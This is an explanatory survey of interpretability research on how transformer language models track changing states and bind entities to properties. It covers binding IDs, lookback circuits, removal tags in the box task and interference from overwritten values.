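Both kinds of model are nearly perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the training length, and then fail abruptly. In an associative model, parity and exact order fail at the same length. In a parity-first model, parity stays accurate at greater lengths than exact order does, so at some lengths the model can still narrow the possible orders to the correct half but can no longer pick the right one. Associative models generally reach longer sequences. In the runs with gradually increasing lengths, they moved from 25 rearrangements to 50 without difficulty, while the parity-first models did not.

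It isn't clear that depth causes these failures. If one layer were enough for each level of the scan, 12 layers would cover 4,096 rearrangements. But the networks that Merrill and Sabharwal trained used almost five more layers for each doubling in the number of rearrangements, and at that rate depth would become a constraint at far fewer rearrangements.

These experiments show that small transformers can learn a scan when it improves their performance on the task. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same mechanism to track situations described in ordinary text.

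### A meaning that settles too late

Limited depth can also cause errors when only two inferences depend on each other, as in the conversation about Fred, his fishing pole and the bank. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) explains such errors as a race. The question's tokens may read the vectors for "bank" before the model has settled the word's meaning, and a correction in a later layer then comes too late to affect the answer.

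Lepori and colleagues tested this mainly on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt contained a clue ("I am holding a fishing rod"), an ambiguous word ("bank"), and a question such as whether the bank is a geographical feature. They asked two opposite questions about each text and counted the model as correct only if it got both right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Two other datasets used the same format. One had texts in which a country's capital had been renamed, and the other had texts that included the gender of a person in a gender-stereotyped profession.

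The model was almost always right without other text, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers inserted up to five random Wikipedia sentences. They then looked for the layers where the meaning of the ambiguous word reaches the question. Attention from the question to that word peaked in the middle layers, and the model's eventual answer was visible at the last token by about layer 20 of 42. Blocking attention to the clue lowered accuracy and blocking attention to the random sentences raised it, but only when the blocking was in the first half of the layers.

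Lepori and colleagues also examined the vectors for the ambiguous word itself. They inserted these vectors into a prompt that asked the model to describe them, and a second language model judged which meaning the description fitted. The random sentences made the correct meaning appear later, at higher layers. In some questions that the model got wrong, the correct meaning never appeared, so the delay can't explain every error.

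In the most direct test, the researchers took the vector for "bank" from a higher layer and inserted it at a lower one, where the question's tokens could still attend to it. This raised accuracy on all three datasets. The gain might have come only from the extra layers of processing the vector then passed through, so they repeated the experiment with the vector held fixed across the intermediate layers, and accuracy improved by a similar amount.

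The size of the gain may be overstated, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers for each question pair and counted a success if any of them worked. But a similar search using random noise helped far less. The method is also not a practical repair, because someone must know in advance which word to move and between which layers. Lepori and colleagues replicated their main results on a second model of similar size and on the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

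Mozer and colleagues argue from these results that a model that fails when only two inferences depend on each other should fail worse in longer conversations. Newer models make the "bank" error much less often, which still fits the theory because no theorem prevents a 42-layer model from settling a word's meaning in layer 5. Training can move such an inference to an earlier layer, but tracking a chain of trades among five people takes more layers as the chain grows, unless TC0 equals NC1.

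## Linking entities to their properties and looking them up

Even in a story where nothing changes, a model has to track which property belongs to which thing. Suppose it reads that Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. To answer a question about what the cup contains, the model needs activations that link the cup to the coffee, not just ones that record that the story mentions a bottle, a cup, beer and coffee.

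Researchers call this link a binding. The model's weights can't supply it, because the cup may contain beer in the next story. The model has to create the link while reading, before it reaches any question, and store it where attention can retrieve it later.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that the model gives both members of a pair the same internal label, a binding ID. In the restaurant story, the bottle and the beer would get ID 0, and the cup and the coffee ID 1. To answer a question about the cup, the model would retrieve the content whose ID matches the cup's.

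In their additive model, the activations for an entity $e$ or an attribute $a$ in pair $k$ are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The $f$ terms represent the word, and the $b$ terms represent the binding ID. The vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ don't have to be equal, as long as the model can match them.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30b, an early open-weight model from Meta. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city.

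If the formula is right, the vectors for "France" contain only the country and its ID, a property that Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. They replaced these vectors at every layer with those the model had computed for the first country in another text, and left the vectors of all later tokens unchanged. The model then placed Alice in the new country's capital and still placed Bob in Bangkok. Replacing a name worked the same way.

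The second prediction is position independence. If the ID is part of the vector, moving the vector elsewhere in the text should not change the pairing. The researchers shifted a token's apparent position without changing its content by changing the rotation that encodes position. Swapping the positions of the two names had almost no effect. Swapping the positions of the countries had a small effect, because the model gave any country a slightly higher probability the later its apparent position was. This happened regardless of which person the question was about, so Feng and Steinhardt treat it as a bias unrelated to binding.

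To test the additive formula, they subtracted the first-mentioned country's vectors from the second's and averaged the difference over 500 samples. The countries' own contributions cancel out, which leaves $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Adding this difference to the first country's vectors and subtracting it from the second's should exchange their IDs. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

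| Intervention | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add and subtract random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of IDs restores the answers because each name again matches its own country. The random vectors show that changing the activations does not by itself make the model fail.

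Binding vectors also carry over between tasks. In texts with three people, the researchers replaced the ID differences with ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the original task's own vectors, 80% with vectors from a task about fruit, 71% with vectors from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with vectors from a set of biographies. Guessing would give 33%. The interventions worked better in larger LLaMA and Pythia models. One question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

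The IDs are points in a continuous space. Feng and Steinhardt found in LLaMA-13b that sums and differences of binding vectors also work as IDs if the vectors of different pairs are far enough apart. When two pairs had nearly the same vector, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between the two.

### Order of mention as a direction

With only two pairs, an arbitrary label would be indistinguishable from the order of mention. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that order of mention matters. Each of their texts lists the contents of seven boxes, for example coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, then a coat, a string, a watch and meat in four more boxes. The text ends with a prompt for the content of one box.

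Dai and colleagues collected the vectors for the queried box label from 1,000 such texts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the vectors line up along one of these directions in the order the text mentions the boxes, regardless of the letters on them. They call a box's place in this order its *ordering ID*.

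They then edited the vector for Box Z at layer 8, moving it along this direction in equal steps. Without the edit, the model answered "coffee". One step changed the answer to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again, and four, five and six steps gave "string", "watch" and "meat", so the model never answered "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, so a fixed step can stay within the same range or skip the next one. Across their texts, though, moving a vector by three steps most often selected the content three places further on.

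Order of mention and token position normally increase together. Dai and colleagues separated them by using texts with filler words or repeated sentences, which shift a box's token position without changing its place in the order. They conclude that the direction mainly encodes order, and they found similar directions in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models. In a plain list where each box holds one item, the binding ID and the ordering ID are the same number.

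### Four groups of attention heads

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that use this order information in Llama-7B. Their texts also list seven boxes in sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and end with "Box F contains the".

They used path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only the signal passing from one head to another. They replaced each signal with the corresponding one from a text about different boxes and objects, and kept the connections where this made the correct answer much less likely. They worked backwards from the output, so information flows through their groups from D to A.

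| Group | Token where it acts | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| D | "F" in the list | collects information about its part of the list |
| C | "F" in the question | reads this information from the "F" in the list |
| B | last token | copies the result from the "F" in the question |
| A | last token | uses the result to attend to "apple" and raises that word's score |

Prakash and colleagues tested what the groups pass on by changing one feature of the text at a time, such as the box's name, the object or the box's place in the list. They found that the heads pass on the box's place in the list. The heads in group A copy the word "apple" directly from its own token to the last token, rather than through the box label, even though the label comes after the object in each sentence and can attend to it.

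The circuit has 72 heads. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output, the model answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as the full model. Random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero, and guessing among the seven objects would score 14%. The test left the feed-forward layers intact, so the 72 heads are not the whole computation.

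Two versions of the model with further training on arithmetic scored 82%, or 72% to 73% using only the same 72 heads. Their circuits had 175 heads and contained most of the original model's circuit. Prakash and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to better information about the place in the list.

Retrieving a fact that never changed takes at least four attention layers in sequence, because each group uses the previous group's output. This leaves fewer layers for any updates that must happen before the retrieval.

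### Lookbacks

The restaurant story comes from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They asked the model what each character believes a container holds and told it to answer "unknown" if the character could not have seen it. Most of their detailed results come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

They describe a general pattern they call a lookback. It starts with a *source reference*, such as the information that Carla is the second character. The model copies this reference to two places. One copy, the *address*, goes to an earlier token, alongside the *payload*, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the token where the model needs the payload. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key, and if the two match, it copies the payload through the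 earlier token's value. The key and value are already in the cache when the model reads the question.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model stores addresses next to anything that might matter because, while processing the text, it has no information about which question will follow.

The model uses two lookbacks to answer a question about what Carla believes the cup contains. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second container. The token "coffee" holds these two order numbers as an address and its own order number, "second drink", as the payload. In the *binding lookback*, the last token of the prompt receives the same two numbers from the question and uses them as a pointer to retrieve "second drink". In the *answer lookback*, it uses "second drink" as a new pointer to find the drink with that number and retrieve the word "coffee".

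| Layers in Llama-3-70B-Instruct | What the vectors contain |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | order numbers of characters and containers, at their own tokens |
| 33–38 | address and payload of the binding lookback, at the drinks |
| 34–52 | order number of the correct drink, at the last token |
| after 56 | the drink itself, at the last token |

The best evidence that the model retrieves a number before it retrieves a word comes from an experiment in which researchers replaced the last token's vector with one from another story. That story mentions the characters and containers in reverse order and has different drinks, and its correct answer is its first drink, tea. The model should answer "tea" if the transferred vector contained the word. If the vector contained only "first drink", the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the original story, which is wrong for both stories. The model consistently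 answered "beer" with vectors from layers 34 to 52, and it answered "tea" in all 80 cases with vectors from beyond layer 56.

In another test, the researchers reversed the order of the two sentences, so that coffee came first and beer second, and inserted the drinks' vectors from this version into the original. Each drink's token still represented the same word but now carried the order numbers of the other drink's position in the story. Inserting the vectors from layers 33 to 38 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer".

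The researchers also swapped the order numbers at the characters and containers. The answer changed only when they kept the drinks' vectors fixed. Otherwise, the model copied the swapped numbers into both the address and the pointer, which still matched, so it retrieved the original drink. An account in which the last token simply copies a word from the story would not predict this difference.

### Who saw what

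Some of the stories also state that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his. In those stories, the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "coffee" instead of "unknown".

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues propose a third lookback for these cases, the *visibility lookback*. The model assigns a visibility ID to the sentence about who can observe whom. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to later tokens as a pointer. When the two match, the later tokens retrieve information about the observed character, which lets the model use what Carla knows to answer a question about Bob.

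To test this, the researchers took vectors from a story in which one character can observe the other and inserted them into a story in which that character cannot. Replacing the visibility sentence's vectors in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown". Replacing the vectors of the question and answer tokens had the same effect after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when the researchers replaced both sets of vectors. They interpret the failure of either replacement alone as a mismatch between an old pointer and a new address, or the reverse.

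The evidence for this lookback is weaker than for the other two. The combined replacement covers every token through which the visibility sentence can affect the answer, so it should work under almost any explanation. The gap is more informative, but it could also appear if the model transferred the information gradually over several layers without a pointer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues also could not determine the payload with only two characters, though their attention-blocking experiments suggest it is the observed character's order number.

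They found the same patterns in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They chose these models because each was more than 80% accurate both with and without visibility sentences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by comparison, got 72% of questions right without visibility sentences and 31% with them. The researchers also ran the interventions only on stories that the model answered correctly, so the experiments provide little evidence about how models fail. With three characters, none of the three selected models could consistently answer the questions about visibility. All three could still answer the other questions, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did so with the same binding and answer lookbacks.

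On BigToM, a more varied set of stories about beliefs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct followed similar steps but encoded the pointers in different subspaces. A probe or edit that works on the restaurant stories may therefore fail on other text even if the mechanism is the same.

### Three signals for one answer

Lists of two pairs cannot show how models look up items in the middle, because every pair is either first or last. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups. They found that order of mention is reliable only near the beginning and end of the list, and that models combine it with two other signals.

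One of their texts says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. Another says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers took the vector at the last token of the second text, from a layer just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the run on the first text. Each possible signal then leads to a different answer.

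| Signal | What the inserted vector refers to | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | the group that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" itself | pie |

If the insertion has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

The causal mask makes the reflexive signal necessary for some questions. To answer "Who loves tea?" with the lexical signal, the token "Tim" would have to contain the information that Tim's group includes tea, which is impossible because "Tim" comes before "tea". But "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim". The "tea" in the question retrieves this pointer, and the last token uses it to find the name.

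Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that this signal is a pointer and not a copy of the answer. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word that does not occur in the first text. After the usual insertion, the model did not answer "cod", which is what one would expect from a pointer with nothing to point to. When they made the insertion one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, it answered "cod".

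When Gemma-2-2B was given 20 groups, the positional signal almost entirely determined the answer if it selected a group at the start or end of the list. If it selected a group in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. The main alternative was the lexical signal when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive signal when it asked for the first. Most of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the positional signal selected.

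The researchers summarised this in a formula. If $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups selected by the positional, lexical and reflexive signals, the score for the answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i = i_R\}.$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms raises the score of a single group. The weights $w$ and the width are fitted to the model's outputs.

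The formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B had an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical distributions. A version that puts all the probability on the group at $i_P$ scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely, but it is a weak baseline because it allows no imprecision. A bell curve for position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the group the question asked for, so a large part of the improvement comes from treating position as imprecise. The scores compare distributions averaged over 150 interventions each, so they don't show that the formula predicts individual answers equally well.

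The blurring is visible in the activations, where a linear probe easily identified the first and last groups from their tokens' vectors, but the vectors of the middle groups overlapped more and more as the list grew. Feng and Steinhardt found that a model confuses pairs with similar binding vectors, which suggests that this overlap can lead to wrong answers. After one of Dai and colleagues' edits, the model gave "map" twice and skipped the coat in the middle of a seven-box list, which may be another example.

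Adding groups to a list also makes the text longer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of a 20-group list. The results stayed close to those without padding, so the number of groups matters more than the length. However, much more filler, up to 10,000 tokens, weakened the lexical signal and blurred the positions of early groups.

In ordinary text, all the signals select the same group. When the researchers made the positional signal agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer both selected. A weak positional signal in the middle of a list is therefore not enough to make the model wrong there, but it affects the answer when the other signals fail. When the words those signals referred to were missing from the text, the model relied on position, and its answers scattered around the correct place in the list.

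### Facts that stay as stated

In nearly all these texts, every fact stays true once stated. Kim and Schuster designed their box task to test whether models follow changes, but Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues used it without operations on the boxes. The visibility sentences in the restaurant stories change what Bob knows, but no drink moves. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, also criticise earlier studies of these mechanisms for not fully examining explicit changes of state.

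Suppose Carla empties the cup and fills it with tea. The cached key for "coffee" still contains an address that refers to Carla and the cup. The token "tea" should get a similar address, so a question about the cup would match both drinks. To answer correctly, the model needs some way to prefer the later drink, and experiments on unchanging lists can't show what that is.

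## Adding, removing and moving objects

The full version of Kim and Schuster's (2023) box task includes the changes that the binding experiments left out. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes, then lists up to twelve operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them from one box to another. The model must then state what a box contains at the end. The table follows an example from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The four boxes not shown hold one object each and never change.

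| Text | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1. | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2. | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1. | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the peach, the watch and the apple.

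If no operation affects the box in question, the model can copy the answer from the description. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) therefore separates these trivial cases from those that require tracking. Kim and Schuster had shown earlier that most of the probe accuracy in Li, Nye and Andreas's 2021 study came from trivial cases, according to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026).

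Early results on the box task suggested that models need to train on program code to track changes. Text-only models of up to 175 billion parameters failed, and GPT-3.5, whose training included a lot of code, was the first to succeed. Among open-weight models, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal found robust tracking at 13 billion parameters after 500 billion additional tokens of code, but at 7 billion parameters only after 2 trillion tokens.

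These thresholds don't hold for every kind of text. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short stories in which characters carry up to four objects between locations, and tested whether a model gave the correct final location a higher probability than a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The Pythia models, which were not specially trained on code, improved from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. People scored 79.3% on a matching two-choice test, with at most 40 seconds to read each story. Drożdż and Heilbron report that the smallest model to reach human level had 410 million parameters, and that two models of about 70 billion parameters were almost always right.

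A model may only need the last sentence that places an object somewhere to say where that object is. Listing the contents of a box, however, requires it to collect several objects and leave out any that have since been moved elsewhere.

### No running inventory

Tang and colleagues examined how models do this, mainly in CodeLlama-13B, a Llama 2 model with extra training on code. The model does poorly at the full task of listing a box's exact contents. With no worked examples in the prompt, it was right about non-empty boxes 12.6% of the time after one operation on the box and 2.4% after seven. Llama-3.1-70B, given two examples, fell from 91.3% to 57.3% over the same range. But when the text contained only one operation, the first object CodeLlama-13B named was correct 91% of the time for additions and 84% for removals. Most of the detailed experiments use only cases that the model got right.

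A model that kept a running inventory would have every object's location available at the end of the text, whichever box the question was about. A model could instead collect the contents of one box once the question names it. Tang and colleagues used linear probes to compare these possibilities, applying them to the last token, the word "the" in "Box 1 contains the".

| Probe | What it predicts for each of 100 objects | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Guessing |
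|---|---|---|---|
| Global | which box the object is in, if any | below 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Local | whether the object is in the queried box | about 0.9 | 0.5 |

Another set of probes detected which objects the text had mentioned. The last token's vector therefore contains information about objects in other boxes, but the global probes could not decode which box each object was in. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

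The figure of 0.9 makes the local probes look better than they are. With seven boxes, a mentioned object is in the queried one at most about one time in seven, so a probe that always answered "absent" would be right about 86% of the time. Recall and precision are more informative. The local probes found 63% of the objects in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they reported were actually in it.

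Tang and colleagues also looked for partial inventories earlier in the text. After "Put the watch into Box 1", for example, the vector at "1" might encode that the box holds the peach and the watch. Probes at these tokens found only 29% of the objects present, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. However, the researchers trained these probes only on the last layer. Later tokens can't read that layer's output, so an inventory they could use would have to be in a lower layer.

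The model could also apply the operations one by one after the question arrives, using a different layer for each. In the example, lower layers would then represent only the peach, middle layers the peach and the watch, and higher layers all three objects. Probes for these earlier contents found no such sequence in either model. They worked best in about the same layers as the probes for the final contents, but they worked less well. One would expect this if those layers represented only the final contents, because the contents before and after an operation mostly overlap.

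These results favour the view that the model gathers the relevant information when it reaches the question, but a linear probe could miss a stored inventory for at least two reasons. The model might spread the inventory over many tokens, as the maze models in an earlier section did with their map. It might also store an object's place in the order of mention instead of the word for it, as Llama-3-70B-Instruct does at first with the drinks in the restaurant stories. A probe trained to find the apple would fail on a vector that records only that the first object is now in Box 1, because the first object might be an apple in one text and a hat in another.

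### Adding an object

To answer the question about Box 1, the model has to find both the peach from the description and the watch from the later operation. Tang and colleagues used path patching to identify the attention heads that find each object. In both cases they found the same four-stage circuit that Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues had described for boxes whose contents never change. The circuit has 106 heads for described objects and 118 for added ones.

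The two circuits share few of the heads that act at the box labels but many of those that act later, at the last token, where the model retrieves the object's place in the order and then the object itself. The heads that first link an object to its box are mostly different for descriptions and additions, but they seem to serve the same function. When the researchers replaced this group in one circuit with the matching group from the other, the circuit still worked well.

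Another experiment shows that the shared heads pass on an object's place in the order of described or added objects. In the first text, the apple is in Box 1 and the jade in Box 2, and then someone puts the map in Box 3 and the photo in Box 1. In the second, the cake is in Box 3 and the orange in Box 1, and then someone puts the pear in Box 1 and the pin in Box 3. Both texts ask about Box 1, so the answer to the second is the orange and the pear, its second described object and its first added object. Tang and colleagues inserted the last token's middle-layer vector from the second text into the first. The model then favoured the jade and the map, which have the same places in the first text. The directions that carried one of these places carried the other equally well.

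A model can find both objects without listing both. In texts with one addition, CodeLlama-13B usually named only the described objects or only the added ones, and it gave the complete answer 19% of the time.

### Removing an object

Removal is harder to study because its effect is the absence of a word from the model's output. Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without a removal sentence and measured how the scores of the mentioned objects changed at the last token. In CodeLlama-13B, adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects, perhaps because it made the task clearer. The removed object's score rose much less, so that object fell in the ranking.

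The drop also occurred, more weakly, when the object was removed from a different box than the one in the question. If someone removes an apple from Box 1, the model becomes relatively less likely to name an apple as the content of Box 0. Tang and colleagues call this global removal and found it in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested. Of three models without code training, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B showed it and Llama-2-7B did not.

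Global removal causes no errors in the original task because each kind of object appears only once. If the apple is removed from Box 1, no other box contains an apple.

To locate the signal, the researchers trained probes to classify each pair of object and box as absent, present or removed. In the example removal sentence, the probes could decode this status at both the object ("jar") and the box label ("2"). With few operations, they were more accurate at the box label, but their accuracy there fell as the number of operations grew, while accuracy at the object stayed about the same.

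They then erased the directions that these probes used, one layer at a time, and ran the model to get its answer. Erasing them at "jar" in the early layers made the model name the jar again. Erasing them at the box label "2" had no effect, even though the probe had read the removal more accurately there. The model therefore appears to use a tag at the object's token that marks the object as removed, and not the more specific information at the box label.

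Word order may help explain why this tag ignores the box. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", "jar" comes before "2", and the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. A tag placed at "jar" therefore cannot depend on which box the sentence names, though the model can still look up where the jar was before.

For additions, erasing the corresponding signal at the box label in some early layers did stop the model from naming the added object, and it didn't affect the objects already in the box. Moving an object combines the two mechanisms, with a removal tag at the object and a link to it at the new box's label.

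It is still unclear how the tag lowers the object's score. Tang and colleagues assumed that the signal refers to the object's place in the order, and tried to transfer a removal from one text to another by replacing the vectors of the whole removal sentence. This changed the answer as predicted in at most about 15% of cases.

### Failures that the tag predicts

If the model removes an object from the whole world rather than from one box, it should fail in situations that the original task never includes. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object, and the last column shows how often erasing the tag restored the object in those cases.

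| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B | Restored (13B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box the object is not in | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% / 59% |
| Same-named objects in two boxes | One pill is in Box 0, and another is in Box 3 with a jar. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% / 74% |
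| Putting a removed object back | The peach is in Box 1. Remove it, then put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% / 50% |

The pills are the clearest test because the text about them has only one sensible reading. The hat example contains a mistake, and a human reader might decide that the speaker meant Box 3 and that the hat is gone. CodeLlama-13B also leaves out objects in ordinary texts, but less often. After a normal removal, it still named 83% of the objects that remained in the box. Erasing the tag brought back the missing pill in almost three quarters of the failures, which suggests that the tag caused most of them.

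The repair is only a proof of concept. The experimenter has to know which tag to erase, and the table gives the result for the best layer. The repair also did little for CodeLlama-13B when someone put a removed object back. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model must then also work out which operation came last, and erasing a tag does not help with that.

Llama-3.1-70B almost always handled the returned peach correctly, so a later addition can outweigh an earlier removal tag in that model. Its 50% repair rate here is weak evidence because the model failed on only 1% of the texts, or about three.

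### Why models trained on permutations differ

The small models in Li, Guo and Andreas's experiments learned to combine rearrangements with an associative scan, but Tang and colleagues found no comparable step-by-step build-up in pretrained models. They suspect this is because the box task's operations name the objects they affect. "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" contains both the object and its new location, but an instruction to swap the cups in positions 1 and 3 doesn't mention which cups are there, so searching for the word "red" won't find the red cup.

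The standard box task is less sequential than Tang and colleagues imply when they describe the models as using a non-sequential strategy on a fundamentally sequential task. With unique names and valid operations, a model could look up the latest mention of every object in parallel and always be right. The weakness of CodeLlama-13B is therefore its removal rule, which ignores the box and often the order, rather than its use of parallel processing.

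Much smaller models also look up the latest mention. *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Raman and colleagues, 2025) tested TinyStories, GPT-2 and Pythia models of 8 million to 1.5 billion parameters on a simpler box task that asks where an object is. Larger models generally did better, and accuracy fell with more boxes and moves. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model, activation patching identified the attention heads that mattered most. In the example the paper shows, the top five heads attended strongly to the destination in the last sentence that moved the object.

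Their second task uses random automata. A typical prompt starts at state a, where action M leads to state b and action K leads back to a, and then asks where M leads this time. More states made the task harder, but longer sequences generally made it easier. This suggests that the model looks for an earlier occurrence of the same state and action and copies what followed, rather than carrying a state through every step, because a longer text is more likely to contain a match. Li, Raman and colleagues also conclude that the models mostly match patterns. The prompt states the result of every step except the last, so the task does not require a model to track a hidden state.

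Accuracy was lowest on a text game in which several people in a shop each get a different fruit and the model has to work out which fruits a person can still have. No earlier sentence states the answer. Models this small also struggle with many other language tasks, so the low scores can't be attributed to poor state tracking alone.

### Values overwritten many times

In the box task, a removal sentence marks the object as gone. Many texts give only a new value, and the reader must infer that it replaces the old one, as when a patient's chart lists successive blood pressure readings. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested whether models can track such replacements across up to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". The text assigned each category between 3 and 400 values in turn, with the categories interleaved, and the model had to give the latest value of each.

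Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. With few updates, wrong answers were mostly the values just before the correct one. As updates increased, wrong answers came from much earlier in the list, and eventually some had never appeared in the text. Psychologists call this effect proactive interference, meaning that older memories get in the way of newer ones.

Instructions to forget the earlier values raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered around the values given just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake question and answer about the earlier values, as if the task had ended, and then a request to track a new list. With this insertion, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it otherwise did after 30 to 45.

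More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed text length. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 100% correct when it had to report two categories and less than 5% correct with 46. Text length and the number of old values per category were the same in both cases, so the drop reflects the difficulty of many simultaneous lookups rather than the length of the text or the number of outdated values.

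Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 series, and also asked for the first value of each category. Across the 39 models with complete results, average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. Average accuracy on the first value was still 25% with 300 values per category. Every model did better overall on first values than on latest ones, though the difference was small for Claude 4.5 Opus. Of the errors on the latest value, 56% were earlier values of the same category, and most of the rest were missing answers.

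Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better, while Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relationship between size and resistance. The second result relies partly on estimated sizes for commercial models, whose developers have not published the actual figures. The second study also includes many mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

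### Why old values win

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, separated the effect of old values from the effect of text length more cleanly. They compared texts that repeatedly reassigned one variable with equally long texts that had no reassignments. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on the texts without reassignments but got worse as old values accumulated. In 331 of its 333 failures, it answered with an old value of the right variable.

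The model usually still held the current value when it answered with an old one. In dialogues about changing preferences, the researchers trained a linear probe on the final layer at the token where the answer begins. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 85%, out of 21 candidates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 82%. With shuffled labels, it was between 3% and 6%.

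The problem appears to be in the attention step. An old and a new value of the same variable have similar addresses, as in the previous section's example of a cup that first holds coffee and then tea. Suppose that the current value has attention score $s_c$ and the $k$ old values have scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$. In a simplified one-layer model, Guo and colleagues assume that the model copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. The probability of the current value is then

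$$P = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}}.$$

If the current value's score is 2 higher than each old one's, $P$ is 0.88 with one old value, 0.51 with seven and 0.13 with fifty. $P$ plotted against the logarithm of $k$ is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle, much like the decline that Wang and Sun measured.

This dilution can't fully explain the collapse in accuracy. In this example, fifty old values together outweigh the current one, but the current one still has the largest individual weight, so a model that always picks the most probable word would answer correctly. Chattaraj and Raj used that setting, and accuracy still collapsed. An old value must therefore sometimes be more probable than the current one. If scores vary somewhat from token to token, this becomes more likely with every value the text adds.

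In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention that went to old values rather than the current one was 19 percentage points higher in failures than in correct answers. Guo and colleagues also took the cached keys of old values from successful runs and inserted them into failed ones, which closed about half of the gap between the scores of the current and old answers. Inserting the current value's key instead widened the gap, so the problem was in the old values' keys.

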